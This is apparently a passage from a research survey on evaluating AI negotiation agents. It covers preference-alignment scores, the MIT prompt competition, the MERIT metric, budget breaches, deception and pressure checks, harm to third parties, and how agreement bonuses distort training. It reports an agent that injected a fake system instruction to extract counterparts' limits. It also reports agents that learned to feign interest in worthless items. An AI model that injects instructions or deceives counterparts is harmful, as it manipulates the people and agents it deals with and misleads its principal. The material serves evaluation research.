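An evaluator can test how well an agent knows its principal's preferences before bargaining starts. The principal and the agent separately rank the same set of possible outcomes, and the score is the share of pairs they put in the same order. For contracts with several issues, the set should include trade-offs, such as a cheaper flat with a longer commute. Repeating some comparisons with the principal helps show how consistent their answers are. If people contradict themselves on 15% of pairs, an evaluator should not expect an agent to match them on much more than 85%.

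After the bargaining, the evaluator can divide the shortfall into two parts:

*v*(best) − *v*(actual) = [*v*(best) − *v*(target)] + [*v*(target) − *v*(actual)].

Here *v* is the outcome's value to the principal, "best" is the best of the outcomes that the other side would have accepted, and "target" is the one the agent would have chosen from them. The first bracket is the loss from misjudging the principal, and the second is the loss from bargaining. Suppose an agent could get any of three books, worth 10, 6 and 3 to its principal. It thinks the principal would most like the one worth 6, but gets the one worth 3. The shortfall is 7, of which 4 comes from misjudging the principal and 3 from bargaining.

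Luck can distort this calculation in a single case. If the agent had failed to get its target and ended up with the book worth 10, the bargaining loss would have been −4, which would wrongly suggest that it had bargained very well. An evaluator should therefore average over many cases. The evaluator can also give the agent the principal's true ranking and run the negotiation again. The improvement in the result measures the loss caused by the agent not knowing that ranking.

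### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

A competition at MIT scored agents partly on how satisfied they left their counterparts. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, describe how 253 people wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations. The counterpart agents supplied subjective value ratings based on Curhan's inventory. The researchers also had GPT-4.5 score each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on self-interest). These were the main patterns:

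| Measure | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Higher | No clear effect |
| Own points, all multi-issue negotiations | Higher | No clear effect |
| Own points, multi-issue deals only | Lower | Higher |
| Joint value, multi-issue deals only | No clear effect | Lower |
| Counterpart's rating | Higher | No clear effect |

Warm agents got worse terms per deal on average but earned more overall because they made more deals. Their average covers a different set of cases from the other agents' average, so they did not necessarily bargain worse.

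Two of the entries show how warmth and dominance can combine. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which reports on a later version of the study with more than 180,000 negotiations, describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to win value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", built rapport first and then used what it had learned to get as much as it could. It did well on agreement, value and its counterparts' ratings.

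The benefit of warmth may be smaller with other models. GPT-4o-mini missed nearly half of the feasible deals in TERMS-Bench, often by walking away, so a rude agent risks losing more deals against it than against newer models that close almost every feasible deal. The prompts also differed in many ways besides warmth, and the researchers did not assign warmth at random.

In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Curhan, who helped run the competition, notes that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side treats it badly. A cold agent dealing with such parties could have a high agreement rate and still leave them very dissatisfied, which an evaluator would learn only by asking them.

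The counterparts' ratings strongly affected who won. The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", sent its counterparts a fake system instruction to list their offers, from their opening position to their best and final one, and assured them that it would not see the answers. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4% of the competition. The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared a detailed plan before each negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues report that this approach reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its counterparts' ratings, so an agent can evidently bargain well without leaving the other side unhappy.

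### Fitting a score to human preferences in AgoraBench

Another approach is to learn from people's judgments what a good result looks like, and then build a formula that predicts those judgments. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, did this for AgoraBench, a test in which an agent shops in nine kinds of market. Some have only one seller, for example, and others have sellers with a bad reputation. The buyer's score is

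MERIT = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR,

where the three parts are:

- CS, consumer surplus, is the buyer's share of the surplus.
- NP, negotiation power, is how far the price fell from the seller's first price, as a share of the distance from that price to the seller's cost.
- AR, acquisition ratio, is how closely the product matches the one the buyer wanted, based on the similarity of their descriptions.

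To set the weights, the researchers showed pairs of negotiations to 180 paid online raters, asked which was better, and chose the weights that best predicted the raters' answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, MERIT scored 0.80 and profit alone scored 0.68.

Suppose the seller's cost is 60, the buyer's limit is 100 and the first price is 120. A buyer who gets the right product for 80 has a CS of 0.5, an NP of 0.67 and an AR of 1, for a MERIT score of 2.20. A buyer who pays 100 gains nothing but still scores 1.40, mostly for having bought the right product. When the product, cost, limit and first price are the same, a lower price always gives a higher MERIT score. MERIT's advantage over profit therefore probably comes mainly from comparing deals for different products.

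The measure of product match is also crude. In this example, saving 10 outweighs any drop in similarity of less than 0.36, but a lens that doesn't fit the buyer's camera is useless however similar its description.

MERIT and the agreement rate can rank agents differently. In the market with one seller and several products, GPT-3.5-turbo made a deal 95.8% of the time and had a MERIT score of 1.16. Gemini 1.5 Pro made a deal only 66.7% of the time but scored 1.32. (Both models are several generations old.)

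Oh and colleagues describe MERIT as covering both the process and the outcome, but it has no term for trust, courtesy or honesty. The raters were onlookers who read conversations between programs. They had no money at stake, did not have to use the product, and would never deal with the seller. MERIT is therefore better evidence of what observers consider good bargaining than of how satisfied the person represented would be.

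### Surveys and ratings from language models

Surveys are slow, and many people do not answer them. In Project Deal, 61 of the 69 participants started the survey and 52 finished it, but most live services could expect a far lower response. Vaccaro and colleagues also had people negotiate with the competition's agents. They estimated that a reliable ranking would take at least 100 such negotiations per agent, or about 20,000 for roughly 200 agents, but they had 1,550. A language model can rate every negotiation, including the failed ones.

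In the competition, agents' ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with people's ratings. If both follow a bell curve, they would agree on which of two negotiators left the better impression about 68% of the time. Like the lie ratings in PieArena, the agents' ratings are better suited to comparing averages than to judging single cases. PieArena's reputation ratings had a higher correlation with people's ratings, 0.73, but those people had only read the transcripts, not taken part in the negotiations.

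A language model's satisfaction ratings may also be biased towards polite phrasing. In the MIT study, one model scored how warm the prompts were, and another supplied the counterparts' ratings. If both give higher scores to the same polite phrases, the link between warmth and satisfaction will look stronger than it would with human counterparts. A better test would compare each prompt's warmth directly with ratings from people.

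A model that reads only the transcript also lacks any information the principal left out of the interview, so it would probably have rated the purchase of the duplicate snowboard a success.

An evaluator can combine the two methods by surveying a random sample of people and using their answers to correct the model's ratings. Suppose a model gives 10,000 negotiations an average satisfaction of 5.6 out of 7. In a sample of 300, the model's average is 5.5, but the people themselves report an average of 4.9. The model overestimates satisfaction by 0.6 in the sample, so the corrected average for all 10,000 is 5.0. This works only if the people who answer the survey resemble those who do not. The evaluator should also calculate the correction separately for each agent, because a model may overestimate satisfaction more for a charming agent than for a blunt one.

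## Checking for mistaken, deceived and pressured agreement

People can be satisfied with an agreement because they have not discovered what is wrong with it. A party logged as accepting a deal may have misjudged it, believed a lie or given in to a threat. Researchers have studied these problems for much longer in human negotiators than in language models.

### The agreement trap

Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson (2010), in *The agreement bias in negotiation*, had people negotiate a property sale in which the two sides' interests were incompatible, so the best result was no deal. Teams of two or three walked away significantly more often than people negotiating alone, and adding a single teammate was enough to produce this effect. A later version of the paper, *Avoiding the Agreement Trap*, defines the agreement trap as reaching a deal that is worse than one's best alternative.

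In a second experiment designed to find the cause, the role that required the most information processing benefited most from a teammate, which suggests that individuals partly misjudged the deal. Individuals also seemed more agreeable than teams, and agreeable behaviour was associated with a greater chance of a deal, so some may have settled to be liked.

Walking away was the right choice in both experiments, so a team that was merely reluctant to settle would also have appeared to show good judgment. There is some reason to suspect such reluctance, because *When are Teams an Asset in Negotiations*, a review of the research, finds that teams trust less, are trusted less, and more often end up in costly legal action because they fail to resolve a dispute. The benefit to the more demanding role suggests better judgment, but only a test that includes cases where an acceptable deal is possible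 could distinguish better judgment from reluctance to settle.

People can be drawn to a bad deal because it is called an agreement. In *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion*, Tuncel and colleagues (2016) asked people to choose nine times between an option that gave them fewer points than a stranger and one that gave them more. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation Mistakes*, people chose the worse option 4% of the time when it was labelled "Option A" and 25% of the time when it was labelled "Agreement" and the alternative was labelled "Impasse". In a face-to-face exercise that counted towards business students' grades, one party settled against its own interest in about 75% of the pairs that reached a deal. Further tests suggested that people were avoiding impasse more than they were seeking agreement.

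An evaluator can repeat the test with the agent's actions renamed from "accept" and "walk away" to "option A" and "option B". If the agent then accepts fewer losing deals, the original labels caused some of the earlier acceptances.

### The dispute over settlement in the courts

Courts have argued for decades about whether a high agreement rate is good. Many send civil cases to mediation, where a neutral person helps the parties look for a settlement that would spare the court a trial.

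Fiss (1984), in *Against Settlement*, objected that a settlement may depend more on the parties' resources than on the merits of the case. A poorer party may be less able to gather the information needed to predict a trial's outcome, may need money immediately, or may be unable to pay for the lawsuit. Fiss also argued that the person who settles may lack authority to consent for a group, that a court has little basis for supervising a settlement afterwards, and that settling a dispute brings peace but not necessarily justice.

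Surplus does not measure whether a party was treated unjustly. If an injured worker has a strong case but cannot afford a trial, the worker's outside option is worth almost nothing, so almost any payment counts as surplus. The worker may be right to accept the payment and still have been treated unjustly.

Supporters of settlement reply that trials are expensive and that the parties should be free to end their own dispute. *The Public Value of Settlement* gives the example of two motorists in a minor collision. They may differ in wealth and feel pressure to settle, but nobody would want them to spend years in court over it. The article also questions whether ordinary settlements resemble plea bargains, in which Fiss thought consent was "often coerced". According to Welsh and Shestowsky, in *Lawyers’ Client-Inclusive Negotiations*, early advocates of court mediation promised parties more control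 and more opportunity to speak than they would have in a trial or in negotiations between lawyers. That promise assumed that the parties themselves would do much of the talking.

Welsh (2001) argued in *The Thinning Vision of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* that the parties' control over mediation had shrunk. Self-determination had originally meant that the parties took part directly, chose which standards mattered and devised their own options. In many court programmes, it had come to mean only that they could refuse the final offer. *Coercion and Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* (2005) notes that people whom a court has ordered into mediation must be free to leave without settling, but that mediation is not always voluntary in practice. A principal who sees only a finished contract and an "approve" button is similarly limited to accepting or refusing the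 result.

RAND's 1996 evaluation of mediation and early neutral evaluation, led by James Kakalik, examined six programmes in US federal courts. It found no strong statistical evidence that they changed the length of cases, the cost of litigation, or lawyers' views of fairness and satisfaction. The only significant effect was that more cases ended in a monetary settlement. This doesn't prove the programmes had no other effects, but it shows that an agreement rate can rise without any measurable gain in what people wanted from agreement.

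Some enthusiasts for settlement would have been content with the higher agreement rate. *Three Things To Be Against* (2010) describes people who see settlement as "an almost unquestioned positive", and says many of the issues Fiss raised need more nuanced treatment than either camp gives them. For an evaluator, that means looking at how each agreement came about.

### Four defects and their checks

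A recorded agreement can be defective in four ways, and one agreement can have several of these defects.

| Defect | What happened | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A party misjudged its own interest | Compare the deal with the principal's limit and outside option |
| Deception | A party relied on something false | Compare statements with the speaker's private brief, then rerun the case with the truth |
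| Pressure | A party gave in to threats or exhaustion | Compare acceptance with a matched run that leaves out the pressure |
| Cost to someone absent | The parties gained at the expense of a person who had no say | Add up the effects on everyone the deal touches |

Mistakes are the easiest of the four to check for. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) calls an agent individually rational if it never accepts a price that leaves it with negative utility. Software can check this by comparing the final price with the agent's limit. The check should cover both sides, since an agent may respect its own limit while persuading its counterpart to break theirs.

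### Broken budgets and overpayment

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to nine models. Both agents knew a product's retail price, but only the seller knew its wholesale cost. The products were cars, electronics and houses, with real retail prices and costs estimated by GPT-4o. The buyer had one of five budgets: 120% of the retail price, the retail price, the midpoint between retail and cost, the cost, or 80% of the cost. Every model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, across 50 products, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds.

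The lowest budget creates a no-deal case. The prompts told the agents to reject any deal that broke their own limit, but no software stopped them from agreeing. The latest version of the paper gives these rates over all budgets:

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
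| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

(The paper's text puts GPT-3.5 above 10% for broken budgets, which does not match its table.)

The averages understate the risk for buyers with little money. No model exceeded its budget when the budget was at or above the retail price. If all five budgets carry equal weight, Qwen2.5-7B must have exceeded the three lower budgets about 20% of the time on average, and o4-mini about 5%. As a seller, o4-mini sold below cost only when the buyer had the lowest budget, while Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost to such buyers in nearly 18.5% of cases.

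This problem did not show in the deal rates. As sellers, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B had above-average deal rates at every budget, even the one where no deal should have been possible. Yet GPT-3.5 earned the least in total, and GPT-4.1 earned about 13 times as much. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per deal but closed too few deals.

These models are all old, and newer ones may break their limits less often. GPT-4o also inferred from the conversation whether there was a deal and at what price, so some of the recorded breaches may be errors in its reading. Having the agents submit binding offers in a structured format would remove that doubt.

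A limits check can still miss a bad mistake. Some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price without exceeding their budgets. This typically happened after the seller asked for the budget early on and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. The seller then aimed its price at the budget. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models overpaid in this way, while the two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did not.

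Suppose the retail price is 100, the buyer's budget is 120 and the buyer pays 110. The deal is within budget, but the buyer lost 10 because it could have bought the same product at the retail price. An evaluator who uses the budget as the reservation value would record a gain of 10. The reservation value depends on the principal's alternatives, not on how much the principal can pay. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) avoids this confusion by telling each agent that it can always trade on the market at its reservation price if the talks fail.

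Buyers with more money also settled sooner. The largest and smallest average discounts across budgets differed by nearly 9 percentage points. Zhu, Sun and colleagues call this early settlement and attribute it to weaker bargaining. But part of the difference is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. Comparing budgets of 100% and 120% of the retail price would be fairer, since neither requires a discount.

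The opposite fault was deadlock, which the researchers define as reaching round 30 with neither a deal nor a clear refusal. Buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. Deadlock was most common among weaker models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. At the lowest budget, the agent is right not to agree, but it should end the negotiation.

### False statements that change the decision

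To find deception, an evaluator can compare what each side said with its private brief, either by hand or with a language model like PieArena's lie judge. Sorting the false statements by subject helps, because many negotiators expect the other side to bluff about its limit but would not forgive a lie about a car's accident record. Sending a message under a false identity, like the fake system instruction in the MIT competition, belongs with the more serious lies.

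An evaluator can measure a lie's effect on the deal by rerunning the negotiation with the counterpart told the truth. Suppose a seller falsely claims to have another offer of 90, and buyers then pay 92 on average. If buyers who know there is no other offer pay 80 on average, the lie cost buyers 12. If they also pay 92, the lie didn't affect the price, though the seller's principal may still not want an agent that lies.

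Silence is harder to judge than a false statement, because a seller who never mentions a faulty gearbox has said nothing false. The evaluator can mark the facts in each brief that the other side would want to know, then count how often the agent withholds them when asked directly and when not asked. Whether withholding a fact nobody asked about counts as a fault depends on the market's rules, so the test should state those rules.

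### Why hard bargaining is not coercion

In the earlier feasible case, the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 100. Suppose the buyer offers 62 and truthfully says it will buy elsewhere if the seller refuses. This is hard bargaining, and the seller gains only 2 of the 40 available, but the buyer has not coerced the seller, because refusing would leave the seller no worse off than before the talks.

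Now suppose the buyer threatens to post false reviews that would cost the seller 20. Refusing would leave the seller with 40, so it accepts 50, which leaves it 10 worse off than before the threat. An evaluator who lowered the seller's reservation value to 40 would record a gain of 10 and treat extortion as a successful deal. The reservation value should change when a dealer makes a better offer, but not when the counterpart makes a wrongful threat.

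Some threats are legitimate even though they would harm a party that refuses, such as a threat to hold a lawful strike or file a justified lawsuit. No formula can separate these from extortion, so the evaluator has to write down in advance which moves the test allows.

A very uneven result is not evidence of coercion either. When DeepSeek-R1 was the buyer, sellers running GPT-3.5 received 14% less for the same products than sellers running DeepSeek-R1. When DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, buyers running weaker models paid only 1% to 2% more. Houses dominate these figures, since the average payment was over $1 million. In Cosentino and colleagues' ten-term car sale, when the two sides wanted different options, such as for the model or warranty, buyers got the option they wanted 63% to 91% of the time. The sellers' habit of accommodating buyers is enough to explain this imbalance without any threat.

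### Matched runs with and without pressure

To measure pressure, an evaluator can save a negotiation just before the message in question and continue it many times from that point. Half of the continuations include the original message. The other half include the same offer without the threat or insistence. The effect of the pressure is

acceptance rate with the pressure − acceptance rate without it.

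If 62 of 100 agents accept under pressure and 35 of 100 accept without it, pressure raises the acceptance rate by 27 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14 to 40. It helps to count deals beyond the agent's limit separately, because pressure does the most damage in those deals.

Pressure often comes mixed with information. "This is my last offer, and I have a train to catch" may be true, and an agent that accepts sooner because of it may be acting sensibly. A third set of continuations can state the same fact calmly. Any difference between the agent's responses to the calm and pressured versions is then due to the tone.

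Language models can stop following their instructions in a long conversation. An evaluator can test for this by making the same offer in round 3 and in round 25 of otherwise similar negotiations.

*When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises three Salesforce studies of agents that persuade and bargain with each other, including the car sale. Another of the three, based on the *MMPersuade* benchmark (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), compares ways of presenting the same sales pitch. A seller agent tried to move a buyer agent away from its preferred choice, for example from a BMW to a Tesla, using text alone, text with a description of an image, or the image itself. Across 450 scenarios and six models, images made sales persuasion about 17% more effective. In tests with misinformation, describing a misleading image made the models more cautious, but showing it made them easier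 to sway. An evaluator who tests only with text could therefore underestimate how easily a shopping agent gives in.

A buyer may change their mind for a good reason, such as noticing something important in a photograph, so the evaluator also has to check whether the new choice is worse for the principal.

The third study followed persuasion through groups of agents. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations, in which 18 to 42 agents posted messages over ten rounds. One agent argued for a policy, and in half of the simulations a second argued against it. After each round, the researchers asked every other agent to choose among seven answers, from strongly against to strongly in favour, and calculated its position from the probabilities it gave to each:

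position = Σ *p*ₖ × (*k* − 1) / 6.

An agent that assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of answers 4 and 5 has a position of 0.58, slightly in favour. This question can detect a shift that the agent never mentions. Venkit and colleagues stress that agents admitted a change of mind in fewer than 0.2% of messages. That figure covers only reversals (0.18%). Agents softened an earlier position in a further 12.4% of messages, so they expressed shifts more often than the summary suggests.

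The study gives weaker evidence about how much of the agents' movement the persuaders caused. With a single persuader, 69% to 83% of the agents in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.10 towards its view. But how far an agent moved next was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's messages it had seen. Some of the movement may also have been drift away from the starting views, which the researchers had assigned according to each agent's place in the network. Runs without a persuader would have shown how much drift to expect.

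The link with exposure was clearer when two persuaders competed. Seeing about 50 messages from one side over ten rounds was associated with a total shift of roughly 0.16 to 0.32 towards that side. Agents that only repeated a persuader's argument had less influence, so a log of who saw which message is useful when several agents negotiate together.

The paper also found that only 73% of the persuasive techniques that GPT persuaders planned in private appeared in their messages. An agent may plan a threat and never make it, so an evaluator who looks for pressure should classify the messages the counterpart received.

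### Asking again after the deal

Welsh proposed a three-day cooling-off period before a mediated settlement becomes binding, so that people who gave in under pressure could change their minds. An evaluator can do something similar by showing the finished contract to a new copy of the agent, with the principal's brief but none of the conversation. If the copy refuses deals that the original accepted, something in the conversation probably changed the decision. The copy might also refuse because it lacks a fact that came up during the talks, so the evaluator should give it any new facts that were true. The copy's role is similar to that of the extra teammate in the agreement-trap experiments, and it also needs testing on feasible cases to check whether it refuses too much.

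Yang and Nyarko asked people again in the web domain experiment described earlier. They call the language model that proposed the new contracts an information fiduciary, meaning a third party that receives confidential information and must not use it against the person who gave it.

Both sides can be honest more safely once they have agreed on a first contract. A buyer with an urgent launch date hides it during the talks, because the seller could ask for more money. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can reveal the date, and the seller can admit to wanting a quick sale. If either side refuses the new contract, the old one stays in force, so neither has to accept out of fear of losing the deal.

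The comparison group negotiated in the same way but kept its original contracts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the two groups gave these average ratings:

| Rating | Original contract only | With the fiduciary |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| Fairness to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| Other side's satisfaction, as the person saw it | 5.64 | 5.99 |
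| Clarity of the agreement | 6.17 | 6.21 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant, but the new terms may not have caused them. The comparison group had no interview, and people may have enjoyed the attention or liked being told that a proposal would benefit both sides. The study also used only one scenario and did not check whether anyone later valued the added terms.

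Some people in the 65 pairs where both accepted may have done so because of the attraction to agreement that Tuncel and colleagues found. In nine other pairs, only one person accepted, so at least some people were willing to refuse. A future study could include a few proposals that make one side worse off. If people accepted those nearly as often as the others, their acceptance would be poor evidence that a contract was better.

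The procedure can fix an omission, such as a missing payment date, because both sides gain from fixing it. It is much less useful to someone who paid too much because of a lie, since the other side can refuse to give the money back.

### Costs for people who are absent

Two parties can both understand a deal and accept it freely while a third person pays for it. Suppose a retailer and a carrier can agree on day or night delivery:

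| Delivery | Retailer's surplus | Carrier's surplus | Effect on neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 15 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Night | 18 | 18 | −15 | 21 |

Night delivery has the larger joint surplus, and both principals would rate it higher. It is the only Pareto-efficient choice if the evaluator counts only the two parties, but it is the worse deal by 9 if the evaluator includes the neighbours.

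To find such harm, the evaluator has to list the people a deal could affect, and how each option affects them, before the test begins. The evaluator can then calculate how much harm the agents cause for each unit they gain. Here, they cause 15 units of harm to gain 6, or 2.5 per unit. The evaluator can also run the case twice, once with the harm to neighbours described in both agents' briefs and once without it. If the agents choose night delivery only when the briefs omit the noise, they need better information. If they choose it both times, their instructions probably give them no reason to avoid harming the neighbours.

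People outside a negotiation can also lose something that is hard to measure. Fiss worried that when a case settles, the public loses a court's judgment on what the law requires. Similarly, a tenant's agent that accepts a refund in return for silence about a dangerous boiler may get the tenant a good deal but leave the next tenant at risk.

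## What happens when agreement is the thing rewarded

Developers use scores to choose between agents and to train them, so a flawed score can lead to agents that negotiate badly. If a deal scores 1 and an impasse scores 0, the best strategy is to accept the first offer, whatever its terms. Few developers would use this reward alone, but some combine a bonus for reaching agreement with a measure of the deal's value. AgenticPay, for example, gives up to 20 of its 100 points for any valid deal. Such a bonus can also reward agents for accepting bad deals.

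### What a bonus for closing does

Suppose an agent's score is its principal's gain plus a bonus *B* for any deal, and zero for an impasse. The agent then scores higher with a deal than without one whenever the deal loses its principal less than *B*. In the earlier no-deal case (seller's limit 100, buyer's limit 80), a buyer who pays 100 loses 20, so a bonus above 20 gives the buyer's agent a higher score for accepting. If the seller's limit were 82, a bonus above 2 would be enough. A penalty for impasse has the same effect, because the agent's choice depends only on the difference between the two scores.

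The three imaginary buyers from the section on counting agreements gained −440 (the Closer), 1,200 (the Selective) and 1,050 (the Holdout) over 100 cases, with 100, 60 and 30 deals. The Closer overtakes the Selective when

−440 + 100*B* > 1,200 + 60*B*, so *B* > 41.

A developer who is only choosing among these three agents could therefore use a bonus of 30 and still pick the Selective, but training the Selective with that bonus would make it worse. It could raise its score from 3,000 to 3,350 by also paying 100 in the 35 no-deal cases, which would cut its principal's real gain from 1,200 to 500.

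A bonus also weakens an agent's bargaining where a good deal is possible. Suppose a buyer with a limit of 100 can make one final offer to a seller whose limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100. An offer of *p* succeeds with probability (*p* − 60)/40, so the buyer's expected score is

(100 − *p* + *B*) × (*p* − 60)/40,

which is highest at *p* = 80 + *B*/2, for bonuses up to 40. Without a bonus, the buyer offers 80, closes half the time and gains 10 on average. With a bonus of 20, it offers 90, closes 75% of the time and gains 7.50. With a bonus of 40, it offers 100, always closes and gains nothing. It never breaks its limit, so a check for broken limits would find no fault.

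### Two early experiments

Lewis and colleagues did not reward agreement in itself. Their agents earned the points they won when dividing the books, hats and balls, and nothing if the talks failed. Some agents also looked ahead, which meant simulating several ways the conversation could continue before choosing each message. Against people, the agents did as follows:

| Agent | Agreement rate | Agent's points per deal | Agent's points, all games | Person's points, all games |
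|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Imitation, looking ahead | 72.1% | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, looking ahead | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The agent that earned the most overall had neither the highest agreement rate nor the most points per deal. The toughest agent earned about as much as the plain imitator, but it left the people it negotiated with much worse off. This is probably partly because it had practised against a fixed copy of the imitator, which was more willing to give in than people were. It reached agreement with that copy 94.4% of the time.

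The reward also encouraged deception. Without being programmed to do so, some agents pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a "compromise".

Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, compared two reward schemes in negotiations over which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause helped or harmed each party by a different amount. A selfish agent earned its own points from any deal and got −0.5 for an impasse. A prosocial agent earned its points only if the deal was Pareto efficient and good for both sides, and got −0.5 for any other deal or an impasse.

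| Pair | Agreement rate | Efficient deals that helped both, as a share of all negotiations | Joint score (best possible average 1.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random offers | 100% | 24.6% | 0.50 |
| Two selfish agents | 88.3% | 74.9% | 1.23 |
| Two prosocial agents | 96.2% | 82.3% | 1.31 |
| One of each | 91.9% | 86.7% | 1.28 |

Agents reached agreement when one repeated the other's offer. When allowed up to 30 offers, even agents that changed clauses at random always reached agreement, so ranking by agreement rate alone would have put them first.

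For the selfish agents, the −0.5 penalty for an impasse worked like a bonus for closing. How much harm it could do depends on the scale used in training. Sunder and colleagues report scores as fractions of the 12-point maximum. If they also trained on that scale, a contract that lost an agent 5 points (about −0.42) would still have beaten an impasse. If they trained on raw points, even the smallest possible loss, one point, would have been worse than an impasse.

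### Agreement and surplus in a tournament

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, by Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues at Yale and Tsinghua, gives the most detailed evidence on how agreement and surplus interact. The researchers first ran a tournament among five models from 2025, in which each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself. Each pairing negotiated 400 cases where a deal was feasible and 200 where it was not, making 15,000 negotiations in total. The seller posted a price for a product, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to negotiate. Only formal offers were binding.

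These are the results in feasible cases:

| Model | Agreement rate as buyer | Share per deal as buyer | Agreement rate as seller | Share per deal as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 47.2% | 95.6% | 77.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 96.7% | 44.9% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.4% | 35.1% | 92.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 34.1% | 95.2% | 57.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.4% | 24.3% | 94.9% | 57.6% |

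Buyers rank in the same order by agreement rate and by share of the surplus, so those that won a larger share did not lose more deals. o3 led on both measures as both buyer and seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of the remaining distance to its limit per round, more than any other seller. Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest among buyers, at 67% per round, and came last on both measures.

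A more capable model may be better at both getting a good price and reaching agreement, but an agent that raises its price may still lose deals. For example, Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded the most slowly as a seller and had the second-highest share but the lowest agreement rate.

o3's success looks less attractive in the no-deal cases, where GPT-4.1 sold to it at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Flash 9.5% of the time. o3 almost never broke its own limit. GPT-4.1's average rate of loss-making sales across all five buyers was 2.3%, exactly a fifth of 11.5%, so it made no such sales to the other four. A test without o3 would have recorded no loss-making sales by GPT-4.1.

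Bergemann and colleagues attribute these sales to o3's aggressive bargaining. The matched runs described in the section on consent would show which of o3's messages were responsible. Whatever the cause, a reward for raw agreement would credit both agents for these deals, and a reward for o3's own gain would credit o3.

### Training by imitation and then by reward

The researchers next trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate selected negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. In the second, they negotiated with GPT-4.1 and learned from a reward. The method, called GRPO, has a model attempt the same case eight times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's:

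advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

It then makes the moves in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

This comparison makes agreement an especially poor reward for a model that already closes most feasible cases. If all eight attempts at a case end in a deal, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. With a 98% agreement rate, this happens in 85% of feasible cases. If the model also agrees in 5% of attempts at no-deal cases, about a third of the groups of eight attempts at those cases will contain both a deal and an impasse, and training will push the model towards the deal. Much of what the model can still learn from this reward is therefore harmful. The agents in Li and colleagues' five-issue negotiations nearly always agreed and never broke the protocol, so a reward for reaching agreement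 and following the protocol would have left them little to improve, even though their deals were inefficient.

Bergemann and colleagues used a broader reward:

*R* = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + utility.

| Part | What earns credit | Maximum contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Messages that contain a readable command | 0.5 |
| Execution | Readable commands that run | 0.5 |
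| Consistency | Not accepting a worse offer than one it rejected earlier, and not proposing worse terms than ones already rejected | 0.5 |
| Utility | The agent's share of the surplus; zero for an impasse or a loss-making deal | 1 |

An agent that follows the format perfectly and bargains consistently earns 1.5 whether it walks away from a no-deal case or accepts a loss there. The paper's formal definition gives a loss-making deal a utility of minus infinity, but the training reward for one is the same as for an impasse.

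Against GPT-4.1, the models had these agreement rates and shares per deal in feasible cases:

| Model and role | Original | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70.0% / 22.4% | 86.3% / 40.8% | 69.8% / 20.4% |
| 8B seller | 80.0% / 32.5% | 70.3% / 60.6% | 78.3% / 31.7% |
| 14B buyer | 97.3% / 23.3% | 71.8% / 44.8% | 95.5% / 22.0% |
| 14B seller | 97.3% / 39.4% | 49.3% / 58.0% | 99.0% / 40.2% |

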